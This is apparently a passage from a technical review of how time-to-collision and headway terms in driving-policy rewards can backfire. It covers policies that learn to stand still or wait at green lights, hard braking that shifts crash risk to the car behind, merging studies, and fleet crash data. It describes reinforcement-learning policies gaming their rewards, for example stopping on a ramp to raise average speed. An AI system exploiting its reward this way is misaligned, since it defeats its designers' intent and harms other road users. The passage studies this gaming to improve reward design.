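| Logarithm, 7 s threshold (Zhu and colleagues) | 16.8 | 7.9 |
| Exponential, one pair of vehicles (Yu and colleagues) | 9.4 | 2.5 |
| Quadratic, 4 s threshold (Kumar and colleagues) | 0 | 3.0 |
| Logarithm, worst moment only | 0.34 | 2.64 |

The quadratic gives the right order here because a TTC of 5 s is above its threshold. At a TTC of 3.5 s, the smooth approach would lose 11.7 points and the order would be wrong again. Lowering the threshold therefore only moves the problem to closer approaches. Discounting hardly helps either, since with a discount factor of 0.99 the logarithm still deducts 13.3 points for the approach and 7.8 for the lane crossing.

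Traffic engineers also add up TTC over time. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) credits Minderhoud and Bovy (2001) with two such measures. Time-exposed TTC is the total time spent below a threshold, and time-integrated TTC also accounts for how far TTC fell below it. With a threshold of 7 s, the smooth approach would score worse on both. An analyst can notice the discrepancy by also checking the lowest TTC, but the learner receives only the sum.

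The cars in the experiments by Zhu, Kumar and their colleagues couldn't change lanes, so they couldn't replace a long approach with a short, fast one. The risk arises when someone reuses the formula in a car that steers. For instance, the 2025 intersection reward by Abouelazm and colleagues applies a capped version of the same logarithm to crossing traffic. Their policy crashed less often than the one without the risk term, so the effect can't have dominated there, but they didn't report how it approached other cars.

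A designer could penalise only the worst moment of each encounter by subtracting points when TTC reaches a new low. This would match how most road surveys record conflicts. The learner would then need the lowest TTC so far as an input, because the same gap and speeds would lead to different penalties depending on what happened earlier in the encounter.

### Standing still and waiting at green lights

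The best-documented bad behaviour is barely moving. *DriveMind* (2025), which compares several hand-written rewards, reports that policies converged to near-zero speed when the reward consisted only of a collision penalty. A more balanced reward, which also rewarded moving forward but penalised collisions most heavily, produced comfortable driving that was often too cautious. Neither reward had a TTC term, but adding one would hardly encourage the car to move, since moving towards other cars would do little to improve a stationary car's score.

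Jaeger and colleagues found a subtler case with the dense reward described earlier, which comes from a planner called Roach and scores the car against a rule-based planner's choices. At a red light the correct speed is zero, so a waiting car earns the full speed reward. Lights in the CARLA simulator stay red for a long time and green only briefly. Some policies learned to keep waiting when the light turned green, because it would soon turn red and they would earn the full speed reward again, and because waiting carries no risk of a collision.

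Many training runs eventually overcame this, but traces remained. One fully trained policy slowed from 4 to 3 m/s as it approached a green light, then sped up to 5 m/s after passing it. Jaeger and colleagues' recordings clearly show the slowing, and they suspect that the policy was trying to catch the next red light.

With the same reward, larger batches lowered the score from 34 to 2 points, as the previous section described. A parked car scored well on position and direction but poorly on speed. By the end of training, the policy had begun to accelerate but hadn't learned to steer. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger batches average out the random variation that would otherwise help the policy escape such a local optimum.

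The Roach reward has no TTC term, so this is evidence about dense driving rewards in general. But Jaeger and colleagues found the same problem with a reward that did include TTC. The nuPlan simulator's score combines TTC, route progress, speed-limit compliance and comfort in the ratio 5:5:4:2. They trained a policy on a sum with those weights, which let a parked car earn full marks for everything except progress, or 11 of the 16 points. In early experiments this reward led to worse driving in CARLA.

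The TTC reward worked in nuPlan because cars start at the speed of the recorded human driver, and because other cars replaying their recorded movements may hit one that stops. With twice as much training data, the tuned policy scored about 2.5 points more than the standard one. Its collision score hardly changed, from 97.4 to 97.2 when the other traffic replayed its recordings, while its TTC score rose from 92.0 to 93.5. The extra training data makes it hard to say what caused either change, but the higher TTC score did not come with fewer crashes.

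### Making progress the only source of points

The remedy by Jaeger and colleagues is the sparser reward from the previous section, which pays only for progress:

$$r_t = RC_t \prod_k p_{k,t} - T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes during step *t*, so the car earns at most 100 points for a whole route and nothing while it waits at a green light. Each factor $p_{k,t}$ lies between 0 and 1 and drops when the car breaks a soft rule, such as the speed limit. A collision ends the drive, and the final penalty *T* is 1 point for collisions and red lights and 0 for other failures.

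TTC is one of the factors in both CARLA and nuPlan. The software projects every road user forward at constant speed for 1 s, in steps of 0.2 s. If the ego vehicle would overlap with anything, the factor drops to 0.5. It stays there for the next 500 steps (50 s) in CARLA and for the rest of the drive in nuPlan.

This penalises a near miss heavily, but less than a crash. After discounting, a car travelling a 1 km training route at 16.4 km/h, the final policy's average speed, would lose about 2.3 points for a TTC violation and about 5.6 for a crash in the middle of the route. Unlike a weighted sum, this method guarantees that order without careful tuning, because a car that keeps half its future progress always scores higher than one that loses all of it.

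The TTC factor still misses some risky driving. Two cars travelling 5 m apart at the same speed pass the 1 s check, and a car with a TTC of 1.1 s is not penalised. In nuPlan, a second violation has no effect on the reward, because the first has already set the factor to 0.5 until the end of the episode. Jaeger and colleagues didn't train a version without the TTC factor, so it is unclear how much the factor contributed to their results. Their policy scored far better than the one trained on the Roach reward, but they had also changed its inputs and used 30 times as much data.

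Rewarding only progress caused the opposite problem in nuPlan. Simulations there last 15 s even if the car finishes its route early, and a car that has finished has no further reward to lose by crashing. Policies drove aggressively to collect progress quickly and took less care to avoid collisions. Jaeger and colleagues responded by giving 60% of the points for surviving each step. In principle, a parked car could then collect 60 of the 100 points, which restores the incentive to stay still, but the trained policies kept driving, again perhaps because nuPlan starts the cars at speed.

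*Beyond Policy Support* (2026), a more recent method that learns from recorded driving, uses a similar reward. It multiplies progress by six factors, including one for TTC, and gives each a minimum of 0.1, or 0.5 for comfort. The minimums are meant to let bad driving reduce the reward for progress without making it negative. However, if all six factors are at their minimum, their product is 0.000005, so progress adds almost nothing to the reward. The total can still be negative, because the reward also subtracts separate penalties for nearly critical TTC and for getting too close to the edge of the road.

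### Habits that the formulas predict

Three other habits follow from common reward designs, although the evidence for them is indirect or missing.

**Driving at the threshold.** If a penalty stops at a threshold and progress earns points, a policy scores best by driving just on the safe side of that threshold. Trained policies settle where the reward peaks. The policy of Zhu and colleagues kept its headway near the top of their reward curve, and Hart and colleagues designed their reward so that the car would settle at a time gap of 1.5 s. With headway, this is harmless if the designer picks a sensible value.

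The problem is worse with TTC, because a car can hold a constant TTC while the gap keeps shrinking. Suppose the ego vehicle is 50 m behind a car travelling at 30 m/s and closes in so that TTC stays just above 7 s. After 14 s the gap is 7 m, and after 21 s it is 2.5 m, with a headway below 0.1 s. The ego vehicle has braked gently throughout and never incurred a penalty from a term with a 7 s threshold, yet it ends up tailgating like the car at the start of this section. A headway term removes the incentive to do this. Even without one, a learner might not learn to do it, because the car gains less than 50 m once and then travels no faster than before.

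Driving at the threshold also leaves no margin for sensor error. Lu and colleagues added random errors of around 1 m/s to the measured closing speed and found that TTC and DRAC were among the measures whose results changed most. At a gap of 30 m, an error of that size can make a true TTC of 5.7 s look like 7 s.

**Following slow traffic indefinitely.** A TTC penalty can outweigh all the reward a car would gain by overtaking. Suppose a car earns 0.05 points per metre, and overtaking a lorry would let it go 5 m/s faster, starting 10 s from now. With ten steps per second and a discount factor of 0.99, the present value of all the extra progress is about 0.9 points. If pulling out involves one second at a TTC of 5 s, the logarithmic penalty subtracts about 3 points. The car therefore scores higher by staying behind the lorry, even if the road beyond is empty for the next hour.

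A bonus for good headway strengthens the effect. The headway reward of Zhu and colleagues is close to zero when there is no car nearby to follow, so a car that could change lanes would earn more behind a lorry than on an open road. Some designers reward overtaking to counter this. *LA-RL* does so, and warns that the usual speed and collision rewards can make a policy too conservative. But an overtaking bonus can encourage needless overtaking, and *DriveMind* found that one of the rewards it tested led to fast driving, frequent overtaking and more collisions.

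**Leaving gaps that other cars cut into.** At 30 m/s, a headway of 2 s is a gap of 60 m. If another car moves into the middle of it, the ego vehicle is left with about 28 m, or 0.9 s, and loses points for a short headway that the other driver caused. It can drop back to restore the gap, which leaves room for another car to cut in, or learn to follow so closely that no car fits in the gap.

None of the experiments described so far measured whether other drivers move into the gap or whether the driver behind has to brake, and many of them couldn't have. Cars that repeat recorded movements, as in the work of Zhu and colleagues, never react to a gap. In nuPlan's reactive mode, the other vehicles adjust their speed but follow the centre of their lane, so they don't change lanes to fill a gap. Measuring both responses would require simulated drivers who choose their lanes as people do, including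 one behind the ego vehicle who has to brake every time it drops back.

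## How can protecting the gap in front endanger the car behind?

When a car brakes harder, it keeps more of the gap in front but loses more of the gap behind. A reward based only on the vehicle ahead includes the benefit in front but not the loss behind. It can therefore encourage risk transfer, a change in behaviour that lowers the ego vehicle's measured risk but raises another road user's risk.

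### Three cars in a row

Suppose three cars are travelling at 20 m/s with 10 m gaps between them, and the ego vehicle is in the middle. The lead car brakes at 6 m/s² until it stops. The ego vehicle responds after 0.5 s and can brake at up to 7 m/s². The follower, the car behind it, starts braking 0.8 s after the lead car does, also at 6 m/s².

If the ego vehicle brakes as hard as it can, it stops 4.8 m short of the lead car. The follower needs 0.8 m more to stop than it has, so it hits the ego vehicle at about 3 m/s (11 km/h). If the ego vehicle brakes at 6.4 m/s² instead, all three cars stop with about 2 m between each car and the next. Any constant braking rate between 6.0 and 6.8 m/s² avoids both collisions.

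| Ego vehicle's braking | Gap left in front | Gap left behind | Lowest frontal TTC | Frontal TTC penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s² | 4.8 m | none, collision at 3 m/s | 3.1 s | 14 points |
| 6.4 m/s² | 2 m | 2 m | 1.2 s | 37 points |

The last column sums the logarithmic penalty of Zhu and colleagues, with its 7 s threshold, at ten steps per second from the moment the ego vehicle starts to brake. Full braking scores 23 points better than the other option, although it is the only one that ends in a crash.

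Penalizing the follower's TTC in the same way does not fix the problem by itself. The total penalty becomes about 65 points for full braking and 73 for gentler braking, because the penalties stop when the cars collide but continue a little longer when both cars stop safely. Gentler braking scores better only if the reward also subtracts more than about 8 points for a collision, including one in which another car hits the ego vehicle from behind.

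The same effect occurs with longer gaps than those in the example. If every gap is 20 m (a 1 s headway) and a human follower starts braking 1 s after the ego vehicle does, full braking leaves almost 15 m unused in front, while the follower hits the ego vehicle at 7.6 m/s (27 km/h). Braking at 5.2 m/s² would leave 5 m in front and 5 m behind.

What matters is how much room the other two cars leave between them once they have stopped. If all the cars start at the same speed *v* and the outer two brake equally hard, the room is

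$$S = g_{front} + g_{rear} - v\,t_{rear}$$

where $g_{front}$ and $g_{rear}$ are the starting gaps and $t_{rear}$ is the follower's delay after the lead car brakes. *S* is 4 m in the first version and 10 m in the second. The ego vehicle's braking decides how to divide that room. If *S* is negative, someone will crash, and the ego vehicle can only influence who and how hard.

### Braking for all three cars

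The delays and braking limits in the first version come from Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025), in *How to Brake?*, who trained the middle vehicle of three to brake in a way that reduces the total harm. The vehicles exchange data by radio, so the middle one knows its neighbours' positions, speeds and braking limits. When vehicles *i* and *j* collide at a closing speed of $\Delta v$, the harm to vehicle *i* is

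$$H_i = \frac{m_j}{m_i + m_j}\,\Delta v^2$$

where *m* is mass. The lighter vehicle suffers more, and the two shares always add up to $\Delta v^2$. In the three-car example the total is about 9, split equally if the cars weigh the same.

The reward subtracts points for harm and for jerk, and adds a bonus if the episode ends without a collision. It also contains a risk term that covers the gap in front (*i* = 1) and the gap behind (*i* = 2):

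$$r_{risk} = -\sum_{i=1}^{2} \left[ \sigma\!\left(-\frac{TTC_i}{\tau}\right) + \sigma\!\left(k_d\,(d_{target} - d_i)\right) \right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The gap is $d_i$, the desired gap is $d_{target}$, and $\tau$ and $k_d$ set how gradual the two penalties are. The formula calculates TTC from the gap minus a safety buffer. As printed, it penalises a widening gap more than a closing one, because a widening gap makes TTC negative, which puts the first sigmoid above one half. Presumably the software handles widening gaps separately.

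Wang and colleagues generated 10,000 emergencies with starting gaps of 5 to 10 m and speeds of 18 to 22 m/s. They compared the trained policies with two fixed strategies for the middle vehicle. One always brakes as hard as possible. The other calculates the single constant deceleration that minimises total harm.

| Strategy | Emergencies ending in a collision | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum braking | 93.9% | 33.6 |
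| Best constant deceleration | 85.2% | 9.9 |
| SAC policy with fallback | 59.0% | 5.7 |
| PPO policy with fallback | 59.7% | 5.6 |

Like PPO, SAC (soft actor-critic) is a learning algorithm. The fallback simulates the policy's braking in advance and switches to the best constant deceleration if that would cause less harm.

A collision rate of 59% is probably close to the minimum. By the same arithmetic as for *S*, the follower's stopping point lay beyond the lead vehicle's in a little over half of these emergencies, so no braking by the middle vehicle could have prevented every collision. Maximum braking did worst partly because the middle vehicle can brake harder than the follower. In one set of tests, it caused more harm on average when the gaps were larger, because the difference in speed had longer to build up. Likewise, under full braking in the three-car example, a follower that starts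 5 m behind hits at 3.7 m/s, and one that starts 9 m behind hits at 4.6 m/s.

A second test, of 5,000 emergencies, used a PPO policy whose training Wang and colleagues had stopped too early. On its own, this policy crashed less often than the best constant deceleration (74.7% against 85.3%) but caused more harm on average (12.2 against 9.9). Choosing between them by collision count alone would have been a mistake if the aim was to reduce harm. With the fallback, the collision rate fell to 59.9% and the average harm to 7.4.

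The learning algorithm, as well as the reward, can affect whether a policy keeps more distance from the vehicle ahead or the one behind. In one emergency, the middle vehicle started at 18 m/s, 5 m behind a lead vehicle travelling at 22 m/s and 9 m ahead of a follower travelling at 20 m/s. The PPO and SAC policies controlling it had trained on the same reward with the same weights. The PPO policy first accelerated towards the braking lead vehicle and then braked fully, which kept more distance from the follower. The SAC policy slowed down for most of the manoeuvre and kept more distance from the lead vehicle.

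### Weights that set a position

Chen, Gong and Yang (2025), in *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases in Autonomous Driving*, use a simpler reward based on distance. A collision at either end subtracts a large amount, such as 3,000 points. At every other step the car earns

$$r_t = C - \frac{f_{front}}{x} - \frac{f_{rear}}{y}$$

where *x* and *y* are the front and rear gaps after small adjustments for vehicle length and minimum spacing, *C* is a constant, and each *f* is a weight. If the distance between the outer two cars is fixed, the reward is highest where moving forward would lose as much in front as it gains behind:

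$$\frac{f_{front}}{x^2} = \frac{f_{rear}}{y^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{x}{y} = \sqrt{\frac{f_{front}}{f_{rear}}}$$

With equal weights, the reward is highest when the car is midway between the cars in front and behind. A designer who wants the front gap to be twice the rear gap has to make the front weight four times the rear weight. The paper's final formula inverts this ratio, so anyone who used it to choose weights would make the wrong gap larger. The error doesn't affect the reward.

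The derivation fits steady driving better than emergencies. In the three-car example, the two gaps together shrink from 20 m to 4 m. The formula also leaves out speed, so a follower 5 m away gets the same score whether it is closing fast or holding steady.

Chen and colleagues tested the trained policy against a fixed rule that brakes at 7.5 m/s² when frontal TTC drops below 1.4 s. They tried 20 braking rates for the lead car and 20 for the follower, from 0 to 7.5 m/s², and ran each of the 400 combinations 100 times. They counted a gap under 2 m as a collision. Where the outer cars left enough room, the trained policy avoided a collision in 99% of cases, and the fixed rule did so in 36.77%.

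Those figures overstate the benefit of monitoring the car behind, because the fixed rule also protects the front gap poorly. If the lead car is braking at 7.5 m/s² when TTC reaches 1.4 s, the ego vehicle can only match that deceleration. The closing speed then stays the same, and the cars collide 1.4 s later unless the lead car stops first. Chen and colleagues do not say how many of the rule's failures happened at the front and how many at the rear.

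Maximum braking, the best constant deceleration and the 1.4 s rule are all fixed, hand-written rules. The two studies show that space in front can go unused while the car behind crashes, and that a policy can learn to share that space with the car behind. They don't show that a policy trained with a reward for only the front gap has learned to brake so hard that it endangers the car behind.

### Has a trained policy done this?

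Front-only rewards like that of Kumar and colleagues are still in use. *Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control based on a Parametrized Deep Q-network with Hybrid Action Space* (2026) has a car-following term that depends only on the gap in front. The term subtracts a standstill distance from that gap, divides the result by a desired time gap to get a desired speed, and penalises the squared difference between the desired and actual speeds. When the lead car brakes, the desired speed drops as the gap shrinks, however close the car behind is.

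*Bilateral Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Better-than-human Car-following* (Shi, Ai and colleagues, 2022) gives the most direct comparison of policies trained with front-only and two-sided rewards. The front-only reward is the one Zhu and colleagues used, with the TTC threshold lowered to 4 s. The two-sided version adds the same TTC and headway terms for the follower, and its policy also observes the gap and relative speed behind. Shi and colleagues tested both on a simulated single-lane loop with ten vehicles, five of them automated.

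| Policy | Mean headway | Mean TTC | Mean jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front only | 1.26 s | 21.0 s | 0.22 |
| Two-sided, same training scheme | 1.73 s | 22.4 s | 0.17 |
| Two-sided, each car learning from its own observations | 1.29 s | 31.2 s | 0.16 |

The two-sided reward slightly raised mean TTC and made the driving smoother, but changing the training scheme raised mean TTC far more. These averages are weak evidence of how much danger the follower faced, because a mean TTC above 20 s comes mostly from harmless moments and a few emergencies would hardly change it. Shi and colleagues also tested the policies behind a lead car whose speed oscillated, which shows how disturbances spread through a line of cars, but they did not count crashes.

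Their reward for the follower's headway peaks when the follower is about 1.3 s behind, so a follower who leaves a sensible 3 s earns the ego vehicle only 0.09 points per step instead of 0.66. As a side effect, the ego vehicle can raise its score by slowing down until the follower is closer.

Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, penalise short headways in front and behind, with a weight of 0.5 each. The penalty is meant to shrink exponentially as headway grows, but the printed formula lacks a minus sign, so the penalty grows instead. In one test, a car 10 m ahead braked at 8 m/s², and the policy learned to change lanes and overtake it. When the next lane is free, this avoids the choice between protecting the gap in front and protecting the one behind. They compared learning methods, not rewards, so their results don't show what the rear penalty contributed.

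A controlled test would train two policies that differ only in the rear term, put a follower with realistically slow reactions behind each, and count front and rear collisions. None of these studies did that. Many simulations used for front-only rewards, including Zhu and colleagues', have no follower, so the problem could not appear in them.

### What happens on real roads

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) analysed the crash reports that American operators of automated cars must file with the government. In rear-end crashes that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, the driverless car was in front about eight times as often as it was behind. Among human drivers the ratio is one to one, since every such crash has a driver in each position.

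That ratio could be low because automated cars rarely hit the car ahead, or because other drivers hit them unusually often. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses mileage data to separate these explanations. The study, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars between 2021 and 2024, excluding motorways.

| Two-vehicle rear-end crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
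|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the car ahead | 0.04 (2 crashes) | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Car behind hit it | 0.26 (13 crashes) | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |

The low ratio in Jang's study therefore seems to come mainly from driverless cars rarely hitting the car ahead. Following cars hit Waymo's cars less often than they hit human-driven cars, though the interval narrowly includes no difference. If hard braking shifted much risk to the car behind, this rate should be higher than the human one. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, likewise found no statistically significant increase in any of 11 crash types over 56.7 million miles. A ScienceBlog article on that study mentions a slight rise in Phoenix in crashes where another car hit Waymo's from behind.

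Still, Waymo's rate of being hit from behind was only 40% below the human rate, compared with 68% for all crashes and 91% for hitting the car ahead. The smaller reduction could be because a car has little control over the driver behind, or because its braking sometimes surprises that driver. Jang considers abrupt braking and finds no sign of it, because driverless cars in rear-end crashes were stationary at impact no more often than human-driven ones (52% against 65%). This is weak evidence, since a car that brakes abruptly may well still be moving when the follower hits it.

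Older data give mixed evidence on whether an automated car's braking leads to rear-end crashes. *Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes* (2021) found that deceleration raised the odds of a rear-end crash by 49% for cars in autonomous mode, and suggests that human followers may not react in time when an automated car slows suddenly. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists 14 actual and two simulated rear-end collisions. Another vehicle hit the Waymo car in 15 of the 16. In eight of the actual collisions, however, the Waymo car was stationary or slowing gradually for traffic or a signal, so there is little reason to blame its braking.

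Crash reports do not record what reward, if any, was used to train the software. They can show whether a fleet's cars are hit from behind unusually often, but they can't link those crashes to a TTC penalty.

### Isn't it the follower's fault?

One reply is that the follower is legally responsible for keeping its distance, so the ego vehicle should protect the gap it controls. RSS divides responsibility this way. In the first three-car example, the follower has a headway of 0.5 s, short enough for a driver to lose their licence in Norway.

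The reply is about blame, but a safety term is supposed to reduce crashes. The crash also harms the occupants of the ego vehicle. The harm formula of Wang and colleagues assigns them half of the harm if the two vehicles weigh the same, and 80% if a lorry four times as heavy hits them. In the example, the ego vehicle could have avoided the crash by braking slightly less and using some of the spare room in front.

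*A Study of the Minimum Safe Distance between Human Driven and Driverless Cars* (2020) describes the follower in a rear-end crash as legally responsible unless the lead vehicle stopped suddenly. The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, doesn't treat these crashes as solely the follower's problem either. In 2024 it began investigating unexpected braking by Zoox's automated cars. According to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), hard braking by these cars contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. Zoox recalled all 258 vehicles and changed the software. The investigation concerned a safety defect rather than liability, but a manufacturer whose cars brake needlessly can't rely on the follower's duty to keep a safe distance as a defence against a recall.

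The reply does have merit when the ego vehicle has no spare room. Every extra metre it gives a tailgater then brings it closer to the car ahead, so weighting the front and rear equally makes the blameless driver in front bear part of a risk that the tailgater created. Wang and colleagues count all harm equally, whoever caused it. A designer could reasonably give the front more weight in such cases and still require the ego vehicle to use spare room when it has some. For the same reason, it matters how a benchmark treats collisions that are not the ego vehicle's fault, which a later section discusses.

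### When a rear term rewards crowding the car ahead

A penalty on a short rear gap has its own drawback, because the easiest way to widen that gap is to move forward. In one simulation by Chen and colleagues, a lorry cut in behind the ego vehicle just as the lead car began to brake. The trained policy immediately accelerated towards the braking car, then braked harder and stopped without hitting either vehicle. Wang and colleagues' PPO policy made a similar move. Both worked in simulation, but accelerating towards a braking car leaves little margin if the sensors are wrong or the lead car stops sooner than expected.

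The problem is subtler in everyday driving. Suppose a tailgater is 10 m behind the ego vehicle, the lead car is 20 m ahead, and all three travel at 20 m/s. Under the reward of Chen and colleagues with equal weights, and ignoring the small adjustments, the ego vehicle should move forward 5 m to the middle. But a tailgater who likes a gap of 10 m will close up again, leaving 15 m in front of the ego vehicle and 10 m behind. The reward then favours moving forward again, and this continues until both gaps are 10 m. With the follower's delay of 0.8 s, the room *S* has shrunk from 14 m to 4 m. The rear term has halved the gap in front, which was the tailgater's best protection because it allowed the ego vehicle to brake gently.

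A learner can discover that moving forward gains nothing only if the simulated followers close the gap as real ones do. In Chen and colleagues' training, the follower kept a roughly steady speed until its TTC to the ego vehicle dropped below 1.4 s, so moving forward did open the gap behind.

This problem affects terms based on distance or headway. A rear TTC penalty is zero when the cars travel at the same speed, so it doesn't reward creeping forward in steady traffic. The follower's required braking (DRAC) is also zero then, but grows when the ego vehicle slows abruptly. Penalising DRAC would come closer to targeting what the designer wants to prevent, much like the merging reward described earlier that penalises hard braking by the car behind.

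Any such term still relies on a forecast of what the vehicle behind will do. A recall chronology published by NHTSA describes a crash in San Francisco in April 2024. A motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind a Zoox car and crossed from one side of its lane to the other. In response, the software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, which helped cause the motorcycle to hit the car. NHTSA's recall notice (2025) lists a motorcyclist rapidly approaching from behind as a situation in which the cars might brake unexpectedly.

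## How does risk move to merging traffic and people outside cars?

A safety term covers only the pairs of road users that its formula measures. On an open motorway, the most important pairs are the ego vehicle with the car ahead and the ego vehicle with the car behind. Merging adds pairs with cars in the lane the ego vehicle joins, and driving in a town adds pairs with pedestrians and cyclists. If the reward leaves out a pair, the policy gets no penalty when those two come close, unless they collide.

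Suppose the ego vehicle joins a motorway at 20 m/s, 40 m behind one car and 18 m ahead of another, both travelling at 26 m/s. The car ahead is pulling away, so frontal TTC is infinite, and the headway is a comfortable 2 s. The trailing car is closing at 6 m/s, so its TTC is 3 s. If its driver takes 1 s to react, the gap shrinks to 12 m and the driver has to brake at 1.5 m/s². A reward based only on the car ahead would give this merge the maximum score, even if the ego vehicle joined more slowly. Blaming the follower is harder here than in ordinary car-following, because the merging car created the short gap.

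### Merging with and without regard for others

The closest test of risk transfer with trained policies comes from Poots (2024), in *RACE-SM*. The ego vehicle enters a ramp at 13 m/s and has to join a two-lane motorway where the other drivers want to travel at about 26 m/s. Every 0.1 s, the policy chooses an acceleration between −3 and 3 m/s² or starts a lane change. A crash subtracts 20 points. At other steps in the merging zone, the reward combines a utility for the ego vehicle with one for the cars around it:

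$$r = U_{ego}\cos\varphi + U_{others}\sin\varphi$$

$$U_{ego} = w_1 v_{ego} + w_2 \min(v_{lead} - v_{ego},\, 0)$$

$$U_{others} = w_3 g_0 - w_4 g_c + w_5 \min(v_{ego} - v_{trail},\, 0)$$

- $v_{lead}$ and $v_{trail}$ are the speeds of the cars directly ahead and behind in the motorway lane.
- $g_0$ is the size of the gap that the ego vehicle chooses.
- $g_c$ is its distance from the middle of that gap, which counts as zero if there is more than 40 m of space at both ends.
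- The weights $w_1$ to $w_5$ are 1/13, 4/13, 15/389, 6/13 and 8/13.

The ego part rewards speed and penalises closing on the car ahead. The other part rewards choosing a large gap and merging in the middle of it, and penalises being slower than the trailing car. The angle $\varphi$ comes from social value orientation, a psychological measure of how much people care about their own and others' outcomes. At 0° only the ego part counts, at 90° only the other part does, and at 45° they count equally. Even at 45°, the penalty for being 1 m/s slower than the trailing car is twice the penalty for being 1 m/s faster than the car ahead, because $w_5$ is twice $w_2$.

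Poots tested each policy on 100 merges in medium traffic:

| Outcome | Ego part only | Equal weighting | Other part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Hard braking by at least one driver | 9% | 2% | 7% |
| TTC to the car ahead below 10 s | 0% | 3% | 9% |
| TTC of the trailing car below 10 s | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Poor position in the gap | 19% | 6% | 36% |
| Average speed when merging | 21.4 m/s | 24.1 m/s | 24.7 m/s |

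The ego-only policy crashed once, so its collision rate alone would not have revealed its risky driving. Poots attributes most of its near misses to pulling out in front of faster cars from a poor position in the gap. All three policies lost points for crashes, which may be why they differed much more in near misses than in collisions.

As the weight moves from the ego vehicle to the others, low TTC values move from the gap behind to the gap in front. Going from equal weighting to ego-only removes the 3% of merges with a low TTC in front and adds 5% with a low TTC behind, which is the pattern that risk transfer would produce. With equal weighting, the trailing car's TTC stayed above 10 s in all but 3 of 300 merges across three traffic densities. (In one place the paper's text attributes the 3% to the car behind, but both of its results tables attribute it to the car ahead.)

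The numbers are small, however. If the ego-only and equally weighted policies were equally safe, chance would produce a difference as large as 5% against 0%, or 9% against 2%, in about one test in 17. The difference in gap position is clearer, though the measure is puzzling. Poots counts a position as poor if $g_c$ exceeds half of $g_0$, which is impossible for a car inside the gap, so the calculation presumably used half the gap's size. Oddly, the policy trained only on the others' utility had the worst positions, even though that utility penalises poor positions.

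A TTC of 10 s isn't very dangerous either. A car travelling at 26 m/s with that TTC would be 46 m behind the average ego-only merger and could avoid a collision by braking at 0.23 m/s². Hard braking is better evidence of danger. It is also less circular, because the reward already penalises the closing speed used to calculate the trailing car's TTC.

The simulated traffic was easy to merge into. In the medium setting, 810 cars an hour entered the right-hand lane, about one every 116 m, whereas busy lanes carry 2,000 or more an hour. The human drivers followed a standard car-following formula in a single simulator, SUMO, and their desired speeds varied by only about 0.1 m/s. A quarter of the drivers in the right-hand lane did refuse to make room, but the ego vehicle detected every car perfectly. Denser traffic with more varied drivers could widen the difference between the policies, or make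 all of them fail.

Poots also didn't train an ego-only policy without the penalty for closing on the car ahead. The results therefore can't show whether the ego-only policy became more dangerous to trailing cars because it protected the front gap or because it ignored them. Its low merging speed suggests that ignoring trailing cars contributed. The formula rewards speed at every step, so a slow car receives smaller rewards over more steps, and its total reward over a given stretch of ramp is about the same. The policy may have had little incentive to speed up, and it received no penalty for being slower than the trailing car.

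### Can a selfish reward protect others?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated this comparison for merging, although several recent designs could support one. Before a lane change begins, *PALCAS* (2026) projects the ego vehicle sideways into the target lane and calculates TTC to both the leader and the follower there. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) penalises short headways in front and behind, in both the current and the target lane. Retraining either system without the measures for following vehicles would show what those measures contribute.

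*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) includes the baseline that Poots lacks. Li and Okhrin trained policies on 1,300 recorded scenes of cars, cyclists and pedestrians in American cities, and tested them on 75 others. They estimated risk by multiplying the probability of a collision by the expected harm. They trained one policy without a risk penalty, a "selfish" policy with a penalty for risk to the ego vehicle, and an "ethical" policy with a penalty for risk to everyone.

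| Penalty subtracted from the reward | Average risk to the ego vehicle | Average risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Ego vehicle's risk | 0.040 | 0.164 |
| Everyone's risk | 0.045 | 0.158 |

The selfish penalty cut the risk to others by more than half instead of shifting risk onto them. Including everyone in the penalty barely reduced it further. It helped more in Li and Okhrin's full system, which keeps the accumulated risk below a limit by adjusting the size of the penalty during training. At the strictest limit, the risk to others was 0.099 for the selfish version and 0.071 for the ethical one. But with a simpler network that had no memory of earlier moments, the ethical version was more dangerous to others than the selfish one at all three limits tested, so including people in the penalty doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will protect them.

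Selfish training can protect others because both parties benefit when the ego vehicle avoids a collision, for example with a cyclist. Li and Okhrin's measure makes the overlap between their interests as large as possible, since it multiplies the same collision probability by the harm to each party. It leaves out crashes between two other road users, such as when a trailing driver swerves to avoid the merging car and hits someone in the next lane. In the three-car case, the selfish choice was harmful because the ego vehicle had to divide limited space between two neighbours. A selfish reward is more likely to be harmless when the ego vehicle can move away from one road user without moving towards another.

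### The car that stops on the ramp

A policy can also raise its score by making someone else wait. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained policies to control automated cars joining a motorway of simulated human drivers. The true aim was short journeys, but the policies were rewarded for high average speed. Policies with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly, while those with larger networks stopped the controlled car on the ramp. The motorway drivers, who greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose even though the stopped car's passengers and everyone behind them had to wait.

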